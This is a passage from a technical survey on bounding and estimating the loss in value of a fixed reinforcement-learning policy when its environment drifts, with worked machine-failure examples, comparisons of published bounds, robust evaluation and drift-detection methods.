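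One step in the proof by Ortner and colleagues does carry over to fixed policies in the live process. They take the policy that is optimal in one snapshot, run it for T steps while the environment changes, and compare its reward with T times the snapshot's average. Optimality serves only to limit the span by D. For any policy that is unichain in the snapshot, the same argument therefore shows that the expected total differs from Tg by at most

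Σ_t (δ_{r,t} + δ_{P,t}·span(h)) + span(h),

where δ_{r,t} and δ_{P,t} are the mismatches between the snapshot and the environment at step t. For example, if q moves back and forth between 0.1 and 0.12 for ever, the machine's long-run average stays within 0.1 of the snapshot's 0.5, however often q changes.

The table shows the published bounds applied to the machine whose failure probability rises from 0.1 to 0.12. Bounds on the optimal average also apply here, because this machine has only one action and therefore only one policy.

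| Source of the bound | Measure of recovery | Bound on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average-reward identity | Bias span, 5 | 0.10 |
| Ortner, fixed policy | Kemeny's constant, 5 | 0.10 |
| Ortner, optimal policy | Diameter, 10 | 0.20 |
| Boone and Tuynman | One plus bias span, 6 | 0.24 |
| Ortner and colleagues | Diameter, 10 | 0.40 |
| Jali and colleagues | Mixing constant M, 5 | 0.80 |
| Exact change | | 0.045 |

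Better constants can reduce these figures, but every bound must depend on some measure of recovery time. Ortner gives a family of two-state chains, where the diameter D can be arbitrarily large, in which a mismatch of δ_P changes the average reward by more than Dδ_P/6.

### Reaching a goal

In tasks that end at a goal, the expected time to the goal replaces the horizon, as in Chen and Luo's bound T(Δ_c + BΔ_P). They show that this bound is tight up to a constant factor using an example with one state and one action. Each step costs B/T and reaches the goal with probability 1/T, so the expected time to the goal is T and the expected cost is B.

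With T = 50 and B = 10, each step costs 0.2 and reaches the goal with probability 0.02. If that probability falls to 0.018, the expected time rises to 55.6 steps and the expected cost to 11.11. A fixed policy's change in cost follows the same kind of identity as before. In the new environment, the policy takes 55.6 steps on average, and each step moves 0.002 of probability from the goal, where the remaining cost is zero, to a state where the expected remaining cost was originally 10. The exact increase is therefore 55.6 × 0.002 × 10 = 1.11. Chen and Luo's formula gives 2.47 because it uses L1 distance and the larger of the two environments' costs.

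In this example, Chen and Luo allow an L1 change of at most 1/T, which can at most double the expected time to the goal. But if the probability of reaching the goal falls by 0.02 instead of 0.002, it becomes zero and the expected time becomes infinite.

### Permanent failure

The average-reward bound breaks down in the same way when a failure is permanent. A machine that never fails has an average reward of 1. A machine that can't be repaired and has any positive failure probability, even one in a billion, eventually fails and earns nothing from then on, so its long-run average is 0.

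The table shows how the average approaches this limit as repairs become slower. In every row, the failure probability rises from 0 to 0.001, so δ_P is 0.001 and the average before the rise is 1.

| Mean repair time in steps | New average reward | Exact loss | Bound δ_P·span(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 10 |
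| No repair | 0 | 1 | None |

The bound is undefined in the last row because the old environment is not unichain. A working machine works forever and a failed one stays failed, so the average reward depends on the starting state. The identity works if the two environments are swapped. The machine that can fail has an average reward of 0 and a bias span of 1/q, and q × 1/q = 1 is exactly the difference in average reward.

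Once permanent failure is possible, the average reward does not reflect further damage. If the probability of failure per step rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the average stays at 0 although the machine's expected life falls from 1,000 steps to 100. Ortner describes a similar example in which the end state gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. One policy reaches this state in one step and another takes 100 steps on average, yet both have an average reward of 1.

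Much of the theory excludes such cases. Ortner notes that the real world has many mistakes a learner cannot undo, then restricts the analysis to environments that allow recovery. Boone and Tuynman assume that some policy leads from any state to any other, and Jali and colleagues assume that every policy mixes in every environment. These conditions are reasonable for studying learning, but a deployed system may not meet them. Guarantees based on recovery do not apply where a robot can destroy itself or a process can contaminate its only supply of material.

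A small measured drift is also no evidence that recovery remains possible, because a new path to permanent failure may add only 0.001 to δ_P. Ortner points out that a learner may need many samples to observe a very improbable transition. If that transition is a permanent failure, the learner first observes it by incurring the loss the operator wanted to avoid.

For such systems, the operator has to choose a finite horizon or a discount factor, and the size of the loss depends on that choice. With a 0.001 risk of permanent failure per step, a machine that would otherwise never fail loses only 4.8 units over 100 steps, but it loses all of its long-run average reward. A spare machine or a backup can make a failure recoverable, and the table shows how quickly the replacement must arrive. To keep the long-run loss below 1% at this failure risk, it must arrive within about ten steps on average.

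When a system can fail both recoverably and permanently, the loss from each can be bounded separately. Per unit of probability moved, drift between recoverable states loses at most the span of future value over those states, while drift into permanent failure can lose all the remaining reward. Suppose the repairable machine drifts by 0.02 as before and also acquires a 0.001 chance per step of being destroyed. Over 100 steps, the recoverable drift loses at most 9.9 and the risk of destruction at most 4.95. Over 1,000 steps, the limits are 99.9 and 499.5, so destruction accounts for most of the possible loss even though its probability per step is twenty times smaller than the recoverable drift.

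## Sharper bounds for a particular policy

A recovery time limits how much one bad transition can reduce a policy's value. An operator who has run a single policy for months usually also knows which states the policy visits and the rough value of each. In one example below, this knowledge lowers the bound from 198, which is vacuous, to less than 10.

### Weighting drift by visits

The mismatch δ_P is a maximum over all states and actions, so one badly affected state determines it even if the policy never goes there. The value-difference identity, in contrast, adds up errors only along the policy's own path. Let d(s) be the expected number of visits to state s from the start s₀, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. These counts add up to 1/(1−γ). Let δ_P(s) and δ_r(s) be the mismatches in state s, averaged over the actions the policy chooses there. Bounding each term of the identity separately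 gives

|V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)| ≤ Σ_s d(s)·(δ_r(s) + γδ_P(s)/(1−γ)).

*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) proves the transition part for a policy run in both a simulator and the real system. It uses L1 distance and rewards between −R_max and R_max. Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −½ and ½, and converting L1 distance to TV, turns its coefficient into the one above.

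The formula needs a separate mismatch for each state and the policy's visit counts in either environment, so counts from before the drift are enough. If every state has the same mismatch, the formula reduces to the basic bound. It improves on the basic bound most when the drift affects only a few rarely visited states. For example, if the only change is a mismatch of 0.01 in a start-up step that each run passes through once, the formula gives a bound of 0.99 at γ = 0.99, compared with 99 from the basic bound.

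Drift that affects only actions the policy never takes does not change the policy's value. For example, if the failure probability at the machine's slow setting rises from 0.005 to 0.505, the mismatch δ_P is 0.5, but a policy that always runs the machine at normal speed keeps the same value.

The same is true of states that the policy never visits, although drift elsewhere can lead the policy into them. Suppose the model of a machine that never fails includes an overheated state, in which the machine earns nothing for one step and then works again. The machine never enters this state, so its value is 100. The table shows what happens if an overheated machine never works again, if a working machine starts to overheat with probability 0.01 per step, and if both changes occur.

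| Change | Mismatch δ_P | New value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating becomes fatal | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| The machine starts to overheat | 0.01 | 99.02 | 0.98 |
| Both | 1 | 50.25 | 49.75 |

Each change alone barely lowers the value, but together they halve it. The visit-weighted bound for both changes is 99, whether the visit counts come from the old environment or the new one. The old counts give the overheated state no weight, but the bound still holds because it treats any misplaced probability as a total loss of value.

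The identity takes the visits from one environment and the values from the other. Using the old values as well as the old visits underestimates the loss here, because overheating was rare and harmless in the old environment. An overheated machine was worth only 1 less than a working one, so multiplying 100 discounted working steps by 0.99 × 0.01 × 1 gives a predicted loss of 0.99, about a fiftieth of the true loss.

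### Measuring drift by its effect on value

Weighting states by how often the policy visits them does not help if every state drifts, because the formula still multiplies each mismatch by the largest possible future value. The indicator lamp that changed colour is an extreme case, since the total variation distance is 1 in every state but the machine's output is unaffected.

A more direct measure of the drift is the amount by which it changes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) call this the *Bellman mismatch*. For any function v of the state, it is

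M(v) = max_s | (r^π − r̂^π)(s) + γ((P^π − P̂^π)v)(s) |,

where r^π and P^π are the rewards and transitions averaged over the policy's actions. The notes prove that

max_s |V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ min{M(V), M(V̂)} / (1−γ).

Let D be the largest value difference. The recursion behind the basic bound becomes D ≤ M(V) + γD, so D ≤ M(V)/(1 − γ). Swapping the environments gives the same bound with M(V̂) in place of M(V).

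The operator needs only one of the two value functions, and may already have V from training. The drift affects the bound through one number per state, the change in expected next value, so the operator doesn't have to compare every transition probability. V does not depend on the lamp's colour, so in that example both this number and the bound on the loss are zero.

If all the operator knows about the drift is its size, the span of V takes the place of the largest possible future value:

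max_s |V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ (δ_r + γδ_P·span(V)) / (1−γ).

A machine with three states illustrates the improvement. A good machine earns 1 per step and becomes worn with probability 0.1. A worn machine earns 0.8 and fails with probability 0.1. A failed machine earns nothing, and a crew restores it to good condition with probability 0.1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the values of these states are 63.17, 59.45 and 57.38, respectively, so the span is 5.80. For a mismatch of 0.02 in every state, the basic bound is 198, the overlap bound is 66.4, and the span bound is 11.5.

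Gains and losses in the same state can also cancel in the Bellman mismatch. Suppose a worn machine's output rises from 0.8 to 0.84 while its failure probability rises from 0.1 to 0.12. The extra output adds 0.04 per step, and the extra risk subtracts 0.99 × 0.02 × (59.45 − 57.38) = 0.041. The mismatch is therefore about 0.001 and the bound is 0.11, while the value for a machine that starts in good condition falls by 0.03. The basic bound adds a separate bound for each effect and gives 202.

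If the value function is an estimate with an error of up to η in any state, the true span can exceed the estimated one by as much as 2η. At γ = 0.99 and δ_P = 0.02, each unit of η therefore adds 3.96 to the bound.

Unlike visit weights, the maximum over states ignores how often the policy reaches each state. If overheating becomes fatal in a machine that never overheats, the Bellman mismatch is 99 and the bound is 9,900, even though the policy loses no value. Leaving out the states that the policy cannot reach in the new environment fixes this case. But if the machine overheats occasionally, the maximum must include the overheated state, and the bound is again 9,900 although the loss is 49.75. Weighting each state's mismatch by its visits in the new environment gives exactly 49.75, but an operator can collect those visit counts only once the policy is running there.

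### Counting how far probability moves

TV distance is least useful when the state is a physical quantity such as a position. Suppose a robot arm always lands exactly 500 mm from its base, and after a small knock it always lands at 501 mm. The old and new distributions don't overlap, so their TV distance is 1, the same as if the arm had landed on the floor.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For the arm it is 1 mm. The corresponding limit on a function is its Lipschitz constant, the most it can change per unit of distance. If two distributions are a Wasserstein distance w apart, the averages of a function with Lipschitz constant L differ by at most Lw. Using this in the Bellman mismatch gives

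max_s |V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ (δ_r + γL_V·w) / (1−γ),

where w is the largest Wasserstein distance between the old and new transitions, and L_V is the Lipschitz constant of either value function. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) uses the same step for long-run average cost, with the bias in place of the value.

To bound L_V, suppose that, under the policy, rewards change by at most L_r per unit of distance between states, and that two states a distance x apart have next-state distributions at most L_P·x apart. Then L_V ≤ L_r + γL_P·L_V, so if γL_P < 1, L_V ≤ L_r/(1−γL_P). *Model approximation* uses this condition to bound the loss from planning in an inaccurate model, and the same condition works equally well for a fixed policy.

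Suppose the arm's job is to stay on a target. Its reward at each step is 1 minus 0.1 per millimetre of error, and each step halves the error, so L_r = 0.1 and L_P = 0.5. After the knock, every landing point is 1 mm too far to the right. At γ = 0.99, L_V is at most 0.198 per millimetre, and the bound on the loss is 19.6. An arm that starts on the target loses exactly this much, because its error settles at 2 mm, which lowers the reward by 0.2 per step. The basic bound for the same change is 9,900.

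The bound is weaker when differences between states persist. In an inventory example from the same notes, two stock levels that differ by one unit still differ by one unit after the same order and demand, so L_P = 1. L_V can then be as large as L_r/(1−γ), and the bound again has (1−γ)² in its denominator. If demand changes, the drift w is easy to measure because it is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new demand distributions.

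If γL_P is 1 or more, the value function may have no finite Lipschitz constant, even when the rewards and dynamics are smooth. Wang and Blanchet (2026) give a family of single-action examples in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*. In one, the state x lies between 0 and 1 and doubles at every step until it reaches 1, and γ is 0.707. The reward is zero up to x = 0.5 and √x − 0.707 above that. The reward never changes faster than x does, and the dynamics at most double distances, but the value function is √x, which is infinitely steep at zero. Moving a landing point from 0 to 0.0001 changes the value by 0.01, a hundred times the distance, and moving it from 0 to 0.000001 changes the value by a thousand times the distance.

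This happens because each step doubles a small difference, while discounting reduces its weight by less than half. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) gave an earlier example of a smooth environment with one action whose value function has no Lipschitz constant, and suggested using a weaker form of smoothness. In Wang and Blanchet's example, the values of two states never differ by more than the square root of the distance between the states. This still gives a bound, with √w in place of L_V·w, but reducing the drift a hundredfold reduces the transition part of the bound only tenfold.

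A policy can also destroy smoothness by itself. If it switches actions at a threshold, two nearly identical states on either side can have very different futures.

Omitting L_V gives bounds that are too small. Lecarpentier and Rachelson state that a policy's value changes between consecutive snapshots by at most L_R/(1−γ), where L_R is the sum of the drift rates of rewards and transitions. The machine that can only work or fail is a counterexample if its two states are one unit apart and its failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 between two dates. The stated bound is then 0.01/0.01 = 1, but the value falls by 16.69. The proof uses a Lipschitz constant of 1 for a function that is bounded by 1/(1−γ). The new value function's actual constant is 33.56, which raises the bound to 33.2.

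### Computing the worst case

An operator who has a complete model of the old environment can compute the largest possible loss directly using *robust policy evaluation*, which finds the lowest value a fixed policy can have in any environment within δ_r and δ_P of the old one.

1. Start with any list of values v, such as the old ones.
2. For each state and action, take up to δ_P of probability from the next states with the highest v, emptying one before turning to the next, and give it to the state with the lowest v.
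3. Average v over the altered probabilities, multiply by γ, and add the old reward minus δ_r. The average of this result over the policy's actions is the state's new value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

The second step lowers the average as much as possible for the amount of probability moved, since each unit goes from the best available outcome to the worst. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this step as an explicit algorithm for an L1 limit, where the probability to move is half the L1 distance. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same pattern for its worst-case transitions.

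The table shows the calculation for the three-state machine with γ = 0.99, δ_P = 0.02 and unchanged rewards. A good machine now fails directly with probability 0.02 and stays good with probability 0.88. A worn machine fails with probability 0.12 instead of 0.1, and the crew repairs a failed machine with probability 0.08.

| Rounds | Good | Worn | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old values) | 63.17 | 59.45 | 57.38 |
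| 1 | 63.06 | 59.41 | 57.26 |
| 2 | 62.95 | 59.36 | 57.15 |
| 200 | 54.87 | 51.38 | 48.86 |
| 500 | 53.64 | 50.15 | 47.63 |
| Limit | 53.57 | 50.09 | 47.57 |

For a machine that starts in good condition, the value can therefore fall by at most 9.60. No smaller bound is valid given this information, because the altered probabilities describe an environment within 0.02 of the old one. Lowering every reward by δ_r = 0.01 would reduce each value by a further 1.

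*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that the method works because finding the worst case for a fixed policy is itself an MDP. In this MDP, an imaginary opponent chooses the transition probabilities in each state and receives the negative of the policy's reward, so the usual MDP algorithms apply. Each round of the procedure above multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Policy iteration is faster. It solves for the exact value under the current altered probabilities before choosing new ones, and it needs only one such solution here because the values of good, worn and failed keep the same order throughout.

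The opponent gains nothing by changing the transition probabilities during the run. Grand-Clément proves that even if they may vary at each step in response to the full history, some constant choice is still among the worst. The value of 53.57 is therefore also a guarantee for the live process, as long as the environment stays within 0.02 of the old one.

Reversing the second step, so that probability moves from the worst next states to the best, gives the highest possible value. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) includes this version. For a good machine the highest value is 72.76, so after a drift of this size its value lies between 53.57 and 72.76.

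Knowing how the machine works can narrow the range. If a good machine has to become worn before it can fail, the opponent can only move probability from good to worn, and the largest loss falls to 8.01. If only the repair crew can change, the largest loss is 3.97. The table compares the guarantees for a machine that starts in good condition.

| Method | What it uses besides γ and δ_P = 0.02 | Largest loss |
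|---|---|---|
| Basic bound | Nothing | 198 |
| Visit-weighted bound | Visit counts | 198 |
| Overlap bound | Nothing | 66.4 |
| Bellman mismatch | Span of the old values | 11.5 |
| Robust evaluation | Full old model | 9.60 |
| Robust evaluation | Full old model, no direct failure from good | 8.01 |
| Robust evaluation | Full old model, only repairs change | 3.97 |

Chow and colleagues compare robust evaluation with a simpler method that subtracts a penalty from each reward. In the units used here, the penalty is γδ_P(s,a)/(1−γ), so the total penalty over a run equals the visit-weighted bound. Both methods give a valid lower limit on the policy's value, and Chow and colleagues prove that the robust limit is never lower than the penalty limit. For the three-state machine, the penalty is 1.98 per step, which is more than the machine can earn. The penalty method therefore gives a lower limit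 of −134.8, compared with 53.57 for robust evaluation. The penalty assumes that every state could have led to the best possible future.

Another test of the methods simulated customers using an online system, where the errors came from limited data. The aim was to find a new policy certain to do at least as well as the existing one. With little data, ordinary planning produced policies much worse than the existing one. Both cautious methods avoided this, but the reward penalty was far more conservative and improved less on the existing policy.

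Robust evaluation can also use a Wasserstein limit. Wang and Blanchet prove that the worst-case value then has a finite Lipschitz constant under mild conditions, even in examples where the ordinary value has none. The opponent can move probability a short distance in any direction, which smooths out abrupt differences between neighbouring states. The limit they prove on this constant is inversely proportional to the radius, so it becomes very large when the allowed drift is small. Neufeld and Sester (2025), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision*, bound the difference between the ordinary and worst-case *optimal* values. If the real environment is at the centre of a Wasserstein ball of radius w, their bound simplifies to

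L_r·w·(1+γ) / ((1−γ)(1−γL_P)),

and it doubles if the real environment may be anywhere in the ball. It requires γL_P to be below 1. The factor 1+γ appears because their rewards can depend on the next state. In their test case, a gambler bets on whether the next toss of ten coins will show more heads than the last one. With γ = 0.45, L_r = 1 and L_P = 0, the bound is 2.64w. The gambler can decline to bet, so the worst-case value is never negative and the difference cannot exceed 1.82. The bound is therefore vacuous once w exceeds 0.69 heads.

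Robust evaluation is pessimistic in that it lets the opponent choose the drift in each state separately, an assumption called *rectangularity*. In reality, one cause often affects many states in related ways. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* gives the example of a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. Rectangularity allows the pendulum to be heavy in one position and light in the next, so the worst case may be a pendulum that cannot exist. But without rectangularity, the opponent's choices in different states depend on one another, which generally makes the calculation much harder.

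### Allowing more drift at later steps

Robust evaluation can also allow for drift that builds up during a run, with transitions changing by at most Δ_P and rewards by at most Δ_r at each step. The calculation starts at the end of the run, where the value is zero, and works backwards. At step h, it subtracts hΔ_r from the reward and moves hΔ_P of probability from the best next states to the worst. The result at step 0 is a guaranteed lower bound on the policy's value in the live process.

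For the two-state machine that fails and recovers with probability 0.1 each, the tightest earlier bound on the error of a 100-step forecast was 2.4 at Δ_P = 0.0001. In the worst case, the failure probability rises by 0.0001 per step and the recovery probability falls by the same amount. The probability that the machine is working at step h is then e_h below the forecast, where e_0 = 0 and e_(h+1) = 0.8e_h + 0.0001h. Adding these shortfalls over the 100 steps gives a maximum loss of 2.24, out of a forecast of 52.5.

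### Planning against the worst drift

Lecarpentier and Rachelson use the same idea to choose actions. They define a policy's worst-case value as its lowest value over every sequence of future snapshots in which each is within the drift limit of the one before. In practice they limit only each snapshot's distance from today's. This allows more sequences, so the resulting minimum is a safe lower bound on the worst-case value, though it is sometimes needlessly low.

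Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS) builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. It picks the action with the highest value at each decision point, and the allowed rewards and transitions with the lowest expected value at each chance point. After one real action, the planner receives a new snapshot and starts again. Replacing the choice of action with a fixed policy's action probabilities turns this search into robust policy evaluation with a growing drift allowance.

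The tree grows exponentially with its depth, so for larger problems the search has to stop early and estimate the values at the ends of its branches. An error of at most η in these estimates shrinks to at most γᵈη at the root of a tree of depth d. With γ = 0.9 and a depth of 6, this bound is about 0.53η. One of the suggested estimates relies on the snapshot bound that omits L_V, so it can be too optimistic.

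The rule for the chance points has a similar weakness. It moves probability to the worst next state from all the others, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose two next states, each with probability 0.5, are worth 10 and 1, a third with probability 0 is worth 0, and all three are one unit apart. With a drift allowance of 0.1, the rule moves 0.05 from each of the first two and lowers the expected value by 0.55. Moving the whole 0.1 from the best state would lower it by 1. RATS can therefore underestimate how bad the worst case is when several next states are possible.

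Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a small grid with a goal worth +1 at each end and holes worth −1. The goal on the right is closer to the start. At first every move succeeds, but over time a move left or right can slip up or down, each with a probability that rises to 0.45. A setting ε controls where this happens, from only the left side at ε = 0 to only the right side at ε = 1. They compared RATS with a planner that treats each current snapshot as permanent and another that knows the true future. The search depth of 6 reached the end of every path, so the search needed no estimates at the ends of branches.

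The snapshot planner always set off to the right, because the first snapshot does not show the slips. RATS always took the longer route on the left, because slips on the right could greatly reduce the return. The snapshot planner therefore did well at ε = 0 and badly at ε = 1, while the returns of RATS varied much less. RATS also had the highest average return over the worst 5% of episodes, better even than the planner with access to the environment's future changes, because that planner maximizes the average over all episodes.

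The experiment shows the benefit of caution, but its drift limit of one unit of Wasserstein distance per time step is very loose. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, the limit allows enough drift by two steps ahead for every sideways move to end in a slip. RATS was therefore planning for much worse conditions than the 0.45 that occurred. The values of ε also cover only some of the ways the grid could have changed, as Lecarpentier and Rachelson acknowledge.

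*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, which Rachelson co-wrote, enforces the drift limit between consecutive steps, without the relaxation. It describes the environment by a few parameters, such as a robot's mass, and adds their current values to the state. At each step, the opponent can change the parameters only slightly from those values. For a fixed policy, repeated evaluation of this enlarged model converges to the worst-case value under the real drift limit. The method requires a known formula that links the parameters to the transitions, and the larger state space requires more computation.

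The paper tests policies on five simulated robots, each with three drifting parameters. The scores measure performance under the worst slow drift a trained opponent could find, scaled so that ordinary training scores 0 and an existing robust method, M2TD3, scores 1. M2TD3 trains against an opponent that can change the parameters abruptly. Limiting that opponent to slow drift during training raised the average score to 2.9, even though the policies could not observe the parameters. When the parameters stayed constant at their worst values, the two versions scored almost the same, 1.02 and 1.0. Because a trained opponent may miss the true worst case, these scores are estimates and do not guarantee a minimum value.

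## Measuring and forecasting the value of a deployed policy

Every bound so far assumes that the mismatches δ_P and δ_r are known. An operator rarely knows them, and has to either estimate them from records of the system's behaviour or judge the policy's current value another way.

### Estimating the drift

Suppose the machine's failure probability stays at 0.01 all year, and an operator records 1,000 working steps in January and another 1,000 in June. The two observed failure rates will differ by chance, by about 0.0036 on average. At γ = 0.99, the basic bound multiplies this difference by 9,900, which gives a possible change in value of 35 even though nothing has changed. Even if both months showed exactly ten failures, the true probability could still have risen by 0.0073 within the usual 95% confidence limit, for which the basic bound is 72.

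More possible next states make the problem worse, because each probability adds its own sampling error. Two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution over ten equally likely states lie about 0.054 apart in TV distance, which gives a bound of 530. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the bound to 1 would take about 280 million observations in each period. The operator would need that many for every state-action pair, since δ_P is the largest mismatch over all pairs.

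Averaging the policy's returns in each period does not use the transition probabilities. The table compares the approaches when there is no drift, so every figure reflects only sampling error. The last column uses complete runs of the two-state machine, which average 100 working steps.

| Steps recorded in each period | Basic bound, two next states | Basic bound, ten next states | Difference in average return |
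|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | 530 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 53 | 1.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.35 | 5.3 | 0.10 |

The error in an average return does not depend on the number of states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a run's return lies between 0 and 100, so its standard deviation is at most 50 in any environment. With a thousand runs per period, the expected difference between two periods' average returns due to chance alone is therefore below about 1.8.

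Returns, though, do not reflect a risk until it has materialized. A machine that has run for 3,000 steps without failing shows no loss, but its failure probability per step could still be as high as 0.001 at 95% confidence, which would lower the policy's value by 9 units. Ruling out a loss of more than 1 unit takes about 29,000 steps without a failure. Returns also measure only past performance, and only for the policy that was running.

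### Forecasting the value itself

Chandak and colleagues assume that each policy's value follows a smooth trend across episodes. An analyst can then forecast a policy's future value by extrapolating from its past values, as with any other time series.

The observed returns supply the series for a policy that has been running all along. Chandak and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate what a policy that has never run would have earned. They multiply each recorded reward by a ratio: the probability that the new policy would have chosen the actions up to that step, divided by the probability that the old policy did. The estimate is correct on average if the old policy gave every action at least some fixed positive probability, but it can be very noisy. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, this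 ratio averages 1 after 100 steps but has a standard deviation of 7.

They then fit a curve to the series by least squares, typically a sum of sine and cosine waves in the episode number, and read off its value δ episodes ahead. They estimate the forecast's uncertainty with the wild bootstrap, which takes the gaps between the curve and the data, flips the sign of each at random, adds them back to the curve and fits again. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast would vary with different noise. The resulting intervals reach the intended coverage as the number of episodes goes to infinity, but there is no guarantee for a finite number.

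Their algorithm, SPIN, replaces the existing policy only if the lower confidence limit on the new policy's forecast exceeds the upper limit on the old one's. Each limit may fail with probability α/2, so the chance of deploying a worse policy is about α. SPIN searches for the new policy on one part of the data and tests it on another, because otherwise the search would tend to pick a policy that looked good by luck.

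Allowing for a trend makes the estimate less precise. If the machine runs in episodes of 100 steps with a steady failure probability of 0.01, a single episode's return has a standard deviation of 35.7. The plain average of 100 episodes then has a standard error of 3.6. A straight line fitted to the same episodes has a standard error of 7.1 at the latest episode, 8.2 ten episodes ahead and 18.8 a hundred episodes ahead. At a hundred episodes ahead, the 95% interval is about ±37, as wide as the overlap bound for a known drift of 0.0001 per episode.

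Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on two simulated problems. In one, a recommender system serves a user whose interests vary with the seasons. In the other, a controller sets insulin doses for a diabetic patient whose sensitivity to insulin changes, and each episode is one day. The existing policy was close to optimal at the start, and α was 5%. The table compares SPIN with an otherwise similar method that assumes no drift, using the recommender problem at four speeds of drift. "Worse" is how often the algorithm's policy did worse than the existing one.

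| Speed of drift | SPIN: worse | SPIN: improvement | No-drift method: worse | No-drift method: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.62 | 0.0% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.28 | 19.8% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.21 | 15.3% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.18 | 11.9% | 0.07 |

The no-drift method failed most often when the drift was slowest. Faster drift made the returns more variable, which widened the method's confidence intervals, so it kept the existing policy more often. When the researchers allowed for drift but removed the safety test, the new policy was worse than the existing one in 38% to 40% of cases at every speed above zero. SPIN's failure rate stayed near its 5% target but slightly exceeded it at the two higher speeds. On the diabetes problem, where values do not exactly follow the assumed kind of trend, SPIN and the no-drift method improved on the existing policy by about the same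 amount, but only SPIN did so safely.

This guarantee compares two policies and sets no minimum value for either. If drift halves the value of the existing policy and every alternative falls further, SPIN correctly keeps the existing policy, but the operator still loses half the value.

The smooth-trend assumption suits a robot whose battery slowly loses capacity. It fails when the robot breaks a leg or gets new sensors, because the value then jumps. Forecasting with a fixed set of waves also requires the overall pattern to continue indefinitely. Statistical tests can check how well the curve fits past episodes, but they cannot rule out a jump in the next one. Researchers have since studied *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates one policy's value from another's data, specifically for drifting environments. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025)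 develops methods for estimating and improving future values that outperformed earlier methods on synthetic and real-world data.

### Testing whether anything has changed

A more modest goal is to detect whether the environment has changed. In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues distinguish several conditions that can hold over time. The strongest is that the transitions and rewards do not change. This implies that every fixed policy keeps the same action values, meaning the expected total reward after each action in each state. Constant action values for every fixed policy imply constant optimal action values, which imply a constant optimal policy. A fifth condition, that the policy used to collect the data did not change, does not concern the environment.

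The test looks for a change in the optimal action values. Testing the transitions directly is hard when the state has many components, and testing the values of all policies would involve an enormous number of policies. For each possible date of change, the method estimates the optimal action values separately from the data before and after it. It gives less weight to dates near either end of the record, where one of the two estimates rests on little data, and takes the largest weighted difference over all dates. A bootstrap then estimates how large that difference would be by chance.

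An operator with a fixed policy needs to know that policy's value, which can change even when the optimal action values do not. Suppose a controller earns 1 each time it presses the button beside the lit one of two lamps, and its policy is to always press the left button. At first the left lamp is always lit, and later the right one always is. The optimal action values stay the same, because pressing the correct button earns 1 at every step whichever lamp is lit. A test of those values should therefore find no change, however much data it has, but the fixed policy's value falls from 100 to at most 1.

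The remedy is to run the same before-and-after comparison on the deployed policy's action values. The objection about the number of policies does not apply, since there is only one. Li and colleagues already use fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method for estimating a given policy's values, in another part of their study, but a test built on it would need its own proof.

Long horizons make change harder to detect. The test's guarantee holds only when the optimal values change by much more than a threshold that grows with 1/(1−γ)² and shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the threshold by 100 but the largest possible value by only 10, so detecting a change of the same relative size takes roughly 100 times as much data. In simulations, the test kept false alarms at the intended rate but missed gradual changes more often than abrupt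 ones, so a negative result is weak evidence that a slowly wearing system is unchanged.

Li and colleagues also applied the test to the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which a phone app sent activity suggestions to trainee doctors in randomly chosen weeks over half a year. The reward was the number of steps walked. They searched the first 22 weeks for changes, learned a policy from the data after the latest change, and estimated its value on the last four weeks. They compared this approach with learning from all 22 weeks.

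| Specialty | Changes found | Daily steps, recent data only | Daily steps, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | At least one | 8,237 | 8,108 |
| Pediatrics | At least two | 7,883 | 7,925 |
| Family practice | None | 8,063 | 8,063 |

These figures are for γ = 0.9. In pediatrics, discarding the older data made the policy slightly worse. Li and colleagues suggest that conditions changed and then changed back, so the data from the early weeks still held useful information. A detected change therefore does not prove that an old policy, or the data behind it, is no longer useful.

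### Measured losses of unadapted policies

Researchers can measure the loss directly by changing an environment on purpose. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues trained policies in four simulated tasks and then ran them, unaltered, under changed conditions (*Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, 2024). In one task, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal without falling into holes. In the original version, every move succeeds. In the most slippery version, the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/3. The L1 distance between these two distributions over directions is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the TV distance is 2/3.

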